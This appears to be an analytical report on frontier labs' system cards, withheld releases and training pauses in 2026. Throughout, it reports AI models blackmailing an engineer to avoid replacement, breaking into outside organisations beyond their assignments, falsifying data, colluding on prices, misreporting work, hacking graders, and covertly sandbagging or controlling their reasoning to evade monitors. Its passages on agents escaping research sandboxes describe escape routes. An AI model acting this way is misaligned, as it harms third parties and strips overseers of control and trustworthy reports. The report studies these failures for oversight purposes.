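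Some of the added material also helps sales. In a test where models run a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, well above the previous best, $5,478. But ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the model was also more determined to win at any cost, colluded on prices and made false claims, which an advertisement would have left out.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

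OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, covered false answers, weapons, cyberattacks, privacy and economic effects. Much of the evidence consisted of sample questions with answers from an early version and the finished model. The group that later became METR tested whether an early version could copy itself and gather resources, and found that it could not do so effectively.

Most of the new tests in Astra's card concern what a model does when it works alone. OpenAI tested whether Astra gets around restrictions, misreports its work, takes instructions from other agents or hides its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard or impossible cybersecurity problems that required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. As a honeypot, OpenAI put a second hidden text in a nearby system that was easier to break into but outside the assignment, to see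 whether Astra would attack that system. Problems of the same kind had led to the Hugging Face attack.

The table shows how often each model misbehaved. None of the figures includes the extra safeguards on OpenAI's products.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
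| Attacked the honeypot | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

Outsiders can repeat only a few of the card's tests. OpenAI used four public cybersecurity benchmarks, but a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. Astra scored 100% on one of the four, which asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a private version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. This avoids the memorization problem, but nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

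OpenAI's own models graded many of the other results. To estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work, the company took 54,218 past tasks from Codex and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step. Another model simulated the software the two models were using, and an automated monitor graded their behaviour. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining each model's written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

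Other conclusions depend on staff judgement. OpenAI introduced three new tests related to designing dangerous viruses and proteins, and acknowledged for each that it was hard to decide what score should cause alarm. It drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set the thresholds. Astra scored far below all three, so their exact levels did not affect the conclusion in this case.

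Anthropic has relied on judgement too. In 2025, it based its conclusion that Opus 4 could not do a junior researcher's work partly on a survey of researchers, all of whom agreed that it could not (Anthropic, 2025). By 2026, its models were scoring near the maximum on tests of autonomous work. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* (thezvi) that Anthropic was "going on vibes" as a result.

In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's outside test was consistent with that, but METR's longer study that autumn, which used internal data, found roughly a doubling on a related measure. The difference suggests that such conclusions depend on which data the assessor can see.

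### Disclosures against the company's interest

In the card for Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values, the model still tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, but it published the result even though it must have expected bad headlines.

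In its shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic describes the behavior more mildly, as "inappropriate self-preservation attempts" that were rare and difficult to trigger, and does not mention blackmail. The two accounts can both be true, because the 84% applies to one contrived situation. But people who read only the summary would not learn how often the model resorted to blackmail in that situation.

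OpenAI disclosed that Astra can control its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, more than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI's monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour, so they work less well if a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tested this by telling models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the correct answer.

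OpenAI also told the models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and to hide it. On questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens other results in the card, since a model that sandbagged would seem less dangerous than it was.

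Astra evaded the monitors mostly when OpenAI told it to, although in one test it wrote less just because it knew about the monitor. In other tests, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. The company promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but it does not say where the limit is.

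OpenAI's disclosure that it finds Astra harder to monitor is better evidence of candour than a warning that a model is dangerous, because it will attract few customers. When OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, it was also telling customers how capable the model was.

Anthropic reported in the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card that, in tests without the product's extra safeguards, the model refused malicious computer-security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk", as quoted in *Section 4a* (hugobowne), an outside summary of that model's card. Anthropic explained that a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

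### Risk Reports and corrections

A system card covers one or two models at release, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the overall danger from its models and the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic released an earlier document of this type, the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, at least four days after it published the model's system card.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which had made it less certain how its models would behave. The Opus 5.5 system card, published the following month, refers to the August report for this assessment, so readers need both documents to follow the reasoning.

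Risk Reports give outsiders reasoning to examine as well as scores. METR could dispute the August report's section on AI research because Anthropic had explained how it reached its conclusion. But the final ratings are vague. In June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the full text. Two months later, it concluded that the alignment risk was "low", but readers can't tell from the labels how much more dangerous it thought its models had become.

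Both companies list corrections at the start of their cards. Anthropic admitted that it had trained Opus 4.5 on more of the public puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test than it had first reported, although the published scores came from a separate set. OpenAI expanded its warnings about the alignment results six days after releasing Astra, so early readers would have missed the useful caveat that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

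### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Google told TechCrunch that its release was experimental, and published a card about three weeks after the release. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. More than a year later, Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation* still listed two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 as having "no formal card". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

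Google's explanation is weak, because people could already use the model, whatever Google called it. OpenAI's is more reasonable, since a model that adds little to what is already available may not need a full set of new tests. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier, so the exception could become a loophole.

In 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more computing power to answer. More computing power can bring out abilities that tests of the standard version miss, so the Pro version arguably needed published results more than the standard version did. Some laws now require companies to publish such reports, which may make these omissions less common.

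### What a long card can still hide

A long system card can bury an important result where few people will look. OpenAI put the monitoring problem at the start of Astra's card, fifth in a list of seven main points. The third point is that Astra is better aligned than Sol, including at "staying within its authorized scope", but an early account of UK AISI's supply-chain test appears far down the page. In that test, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out such access more explicitly.

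OpenAI's account of the test does not give a rate for Sol. According to UK AISI's figures later that month, Astra's rate of completed attacks was more than four times Sol's. The claim at the top of the card is therefore true of OpenAI's own tests but not of this one, and few readers of the summary would have known that.

The same example supports the objection that companies choose their own tests. OpenAI's honeypot and UK AISI's simulation both gave Astra a very hard cybersecurity problem and an improper way to make progress. Astra never attacked the honeypot, but it attacked outside targets in 12% of the runs where UK AISI's instructions didn't specify whether it could. OpenAI warns that the lack of attacks on its honeypot is limited evidence, and it deserves some credit for publishing UK AISI's result.

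Outside reviewers have found similar problems in Anthropic's system cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty but points out that most of the graders came from the same family as the model they graded, so their agreement proves little if the models share a blind spot. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims and understated how much safety had worsened in some areas. It found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

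Tests that companies choose themselves are still better than none. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. But Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) observes that the evidence most important to a release decision may stay inside the company. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of Astra's card as a public summary of an internal report, without details that could help attackers.

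Test results may mislead even an honest company with well-chosen tests if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and found that its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

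Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs. If it suspected a test in half of the runs and behaved well in those only for that reason, all 17 cases would have come from the other 5,000. Its rate when it suspected nothing would then be 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. But this calculation assumes that Astra writes down its suspicions, and OpenAI's monitoring results suggest that it may leave a good deal out.

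Suspecting that an environment is simulated does not always make a model behave better, either. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know whether this made it more willing to attack. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went outside their assignments.

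## Models withheld or released to limited users in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept finished models from paying customers in some form, mostly because they feared that the models would help people carry out cyberattacks. This is usually a bigger sacrifice than publishing a worrying system card, because a company can publish the card and still sell the model the same day.

### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

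Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). These organisations could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic said it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

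The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Google competes directly with Anthropic, so Anthropic evidently wasn't using the restriction to keep the model from all its rivals.

9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic expanded the programme in early June to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, according to Fortune (2026). The public release gave customers a model of the same class, with stronger safeguards, nine weeks after the April announcement. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both models until July.

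### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users a version that refuses advanced cyber requests within days.

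OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved a planned October release after internal safety tests. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agent with these faults might enter a system without permission and then mislead its user about what it had done. Checking customers' identities would not have solved this, because the model could do harm while working for an honest customer.

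OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which never went on sale. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new model was available the same day to several groups of paying ChatGPT users and to developers. OpenAI rated this model Critical for cyberattacks too. Eleven weeks earlier, it had launched a Critical model in stages. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model to reach the High level for speeding up AI development, and OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

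### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners through its Fairwind programme. It said that subscribers to its most expensive plan and paying developers would get access next, but gave no date, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

After about two weeks, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to two of its paid plans, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google had used that time to test its safeguards further, and that it reserved a version with looser limits on cyber work for vetted specialists. Google also planned to admit hundreds of new partners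 to Fairwind, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had also delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

| Model | First limited access | Wider release | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 with stronger safeguards | 9 weeks |
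| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned for the following days, without the strongest cyber functions | Days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Mid-October, to paying users | About 2 weeks |

### How tiered access works

Under tiered access, a company gives different customers different versions of a model, or the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model. They differ in what the surrounding system allows.

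When an ordinary Fable 5 subscriber asks for a working attack on a software flaw, the safeguards treat the request as high-risk and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* describes this design. Approved security teams can use Mythos 5, which can answer the same request itself.

Ordinary customers may lose little outside the blocked subjects. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work by AI agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap is probably much larger for professional biologists, whose questions the first version of Fable mostly refused to answer.

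Organisations apply for the less restricted version through one of two programmes, one for security teams and the other for life scientists. Google vets organisations for Fairwind, limits access to approved teams within them, and forbids partners to share or resell it. Vetting the organisation alone would not prevent misuse by a dishonest employee or by someone who obtains a lost password.

This risk grows as a programme expands. Suppose each of 200 organisations has 20 approved users, and each user's account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year. The programme can expect

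200 × 20 × 0.001 = 4

stolen accounts a year, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. With 1,000 organisations of the same size, the expected number rises to 20. A company therefore has to watch what approved users do after it lets them in.

Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule for Fable also covers Mythos users by default, to allow monitoring. Some businesses refuse to let a supplier store their data, so Anthropic is preparing a system that monitors records held on the customer's own computers. Until it is ready, some approved security customers are exempt from the 30-day rule.

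Tiered access costs a company much less than withholding a model completely. The company can still sell the model to nearly everyone. It loses only the sales that depend on the blocked functions, and it recovers some of those from vetted customers. A tiered release is therefore weaker evidence of care than withholding the model.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic has told investors about the financial costs in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report from a draft that new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue. Anthropic also wrote that a company can stay at the frontier only by continually releasing new models, with each release overlapping the next. If so, every month without a new model reduces sales. In the version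 filed on 26 October, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so these passages deserve more trust than a blog post. But companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning that safety could reduce revenue includes no estimate of the amount. Anthropic also told investors in the same draft that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI.

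The prospectus also gives a commercial reason for caution. Anthropic may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovers a dangerous ability too late, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Withholding a model for a few weeks may cost less than withdrawing it after customers have built their work around it.

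Amodei put the length of the Mythos delay at about four months. He wrote in October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he added, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. He was answering a critic, and he is the only source for the February date. Outsiders can confirm only the nine weeks from April to June. Ordinary testing would have taken up some of the earlier time anyway, so four months is probably an upper estimate of the delay due to caution.

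The lost revenue depends on how much customers would have spent on the model, which nobody outside the company can determine. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If an immediate release had raised sales by 10%, four months of delay would have cost about $1.1 billion. A 2% increase would put the cost at about $220 million.

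Either sum would be small beside the roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June, according to the prospectus figures Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi). He also reports that revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Together with the half-year total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Sales more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic was withholding its best model, and grew more slowly in the quarter after the model's general release. Other things affected sales in both periods, so this doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but the company could clearly grow very fast without selling Mythos to everyone.

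Some of the costs continued after the release. Mowshowitz lists the data-retention rule for Fable among the reasons for the weaker third quarter, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win customers. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was again withholding new models from general release.

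Anthropic's loss of technical lead is harder to estimate. Four months is more than twice the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. However, a company's own researchers can still use a model to build the next one during a limited release, so Anthropic may have given up less of its lead in research than in sales.

In return, software companies got time to fix their products. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. By then, the first Glasswing partners had had access to Mythos for about six months.

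OpenAI probably lost less by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had released it in October as planned, customers would have had it for two and a half to seven weeks before GPT-6.2 replaced it, and they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 also did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so customers who waited got a considerably better product. Google's delay was shorter, at two weeks.

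### Commercial reasons to hold back

A shortage of computing power could also explain a limited release. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* on the independent site Claude Fast. Anthropic was also buying more computing capacity. In April it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and between May and October it signed or amended several agreements with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

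So Anthropic may have had too few chips to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April, which would have made withholding it much less of a sacrifice. But a company short only of chips can raise the price or limit how much each customer uses. It doesn't need to choose security teams as its first customers, or to block questions about cyberattacks once it sells the model widely. A shortage explains Google's decisions even less well, because Argon went on general sale at half its normal price, and a discount would tend to increase demand.

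Publicity is a more plausible motive. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that the unusual decision "could pay off in the long run", as Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares. A model that is too dangerous to sell is also very capable, and people often want a product more when they can't have it. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, set a precedent in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake text.

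Investors weren't put off, and Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion in April to $965 billion by the end of June, though its revenue was also rising quickly. But the danger was more than a marketing claim. UK AISI's tests supported it, and Willison, who has often criticised AI companies' safeguards, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic also didn't choose when the model first drew attention, because Fortune revealed it in March after a data leak.

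Publicity is a weak explanation for OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company told customers that its newest model overstepped its instructions and reported poorly on its own work. OpenAI may have expected some credit for its honesty, but it could have skipped a version number without giving a reason.

A company can also hold a model back more easily if it already sells a strong product. Anthropic had its Opus models, and on 28 May it released Opus 4.8 and promised Mythos-level models for everyone within weeks, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra. Google was in a weaker position, since it had dropped its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro and was trying to catch up with both rivals, and it opened Argon to paying users after two weeks. These cases fit the explanation, but there are too few of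 them to establish a rule.

### The US restriction of June 2026

Government restrictions can also lead a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a private letter. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The rule applied in every country, including the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

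The department had reportedly acted after Amazon and other companies warned it that jailbreaks could defeat the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic defended the safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to reportedly about 100 American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

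Customers' loss of access to Fable 5 in June provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, because the company had put the models on sale and wanted to keep selling them. Customers would have noticed little difference from a voluntary withdrawal. If the warnings were right, the episode suggests that Anthropic had released the models before their safeguards were good enough.

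In late June 2026, Sam Altman said that, at the government's request, OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. A limited release that summer could therefore look like a company's own precaution even though officials had asked for it.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the June order, so fear of such an order is a less likely reason for that decision. OpenAI and Google made their September decisions knowing that the government had recently forced a leading model off the market within three days of its release. Giving a new model first to security specialists, and in Google's case to governments, was also a sensible way to avoid a similar order.

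## Training pauses and delays in 2026

Restricting a model's release does not prevent harm the model causes while the company is still training and testing it. In 2026, models from four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some of their training.

The pauses affected different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and is rewarded for success. The model can use these tools to affect the outside world if the company has not isolated it properly. Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation of models, while pausing reinforcement learning delays work on an existing model.

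### The break-ins during tests

In mid-July, the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in September that the agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the system that graded them.

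Three other companies disclosed break-ins over the next two months:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it did not name.
- Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test by the security startup Irregular. It blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model access to the internet.
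- Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents.

There may be more cases that nobody has found or disclosed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In late September, the evaluator Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

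The known break-ins had no significant consequences, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, but the incidents show that several leading companies could not reliably contain their models.

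### The employees' letter

By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

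In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the letter asked for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, not for an immediate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability.

Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China, and seeking rules that favour their own companies (regulatory capture). They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The signatories could reply that a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, as in the two-company game. But signing the letter required no sacrifice from their employers, so it is weak evidence of what those employers would do. The pauses are better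 evidence because the companies acted without waiting for a government or for each other.

### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down in the summer

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said this hold ended on 28 August, six days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

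The monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds about 20% to computing, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, not of all OpenAI's computing, and that the figure varies with the task. OpenAI requires monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning and tests with tools. It also monitors all use of Astra. Like Anthropic's classifiers, the system starts with detectors that need little computing and passes anything suspicious to more powerful models, which in OpenAI's case are AI agents.

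If OpenAI has a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the amount of monitored work they can do to

1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83

of what it was. The loss of 17% is equivalent to stopping that work for about two months every year. OpenAI could make up for it by buying more chips, but it would then pay in money instead of time.

Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause, but the company had stopped some of its work that summer. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities. For several weeks it had also stopped using some of the riskier simulated environments in which models practise during reinforcement learning. Halting the tests prevented further break-ins, but Anthropic also learned less about what its models could do, so a long halt could have made them less safe.

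### OpenAI's September pause

The August pause covered models that OpenAI meant to release. In September, an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and ordinary internal use of all its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but this is probably a mistake, since OpenAI would otherwise have waited 18 days before pausing. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

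During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and wrote that it had found no easy way for the agents to escape while also hiding their activity from its monitors. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

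Outsiders can check some of these results. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, whose developers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

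According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a quarter of production engineering work had stopped while engineers strengthened the company's defences in a security sprint. This suggests that the security response affected OpenAI's products as well as its research, but outsiders can't calculate how much work was lost without knowing how long the sprint lasted.

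### Amodei's case for going slower

Amodei published the first of his two essays about a week before the September pause. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought models behaved badly in ways researchers could learn from, and that AI was speeding up its own development. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

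Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. He argued that the other two steps needed the whole industry or other governments.

Altman replied within days. He accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but added that "we do not mean 'stopping'", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said that older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and that companies now needed tools to make development itself safe. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before any reinforcement learning run that it expected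 to make its frontier models significantly more capable. He saw no need to wait for legislation before starting such work.

Both men described something much smaller than the pause some critics of the industry want. The training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, while Amodei's argument was about gaining a year or two.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

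Anthropic had separately stopped the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

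Some press reports treated the two decisions as one. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, and that model will then need further training and tests before customers can use it. The hold on releases applies to existing models and lasts until the classifiers improve. But CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the release of its next model to January, and Johnson describes a six-week delay to a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two decisions.

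The table lists the pauses and delays.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to August | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Other training |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Training outside that group |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
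| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and ordinary internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of its defences by AI agents |
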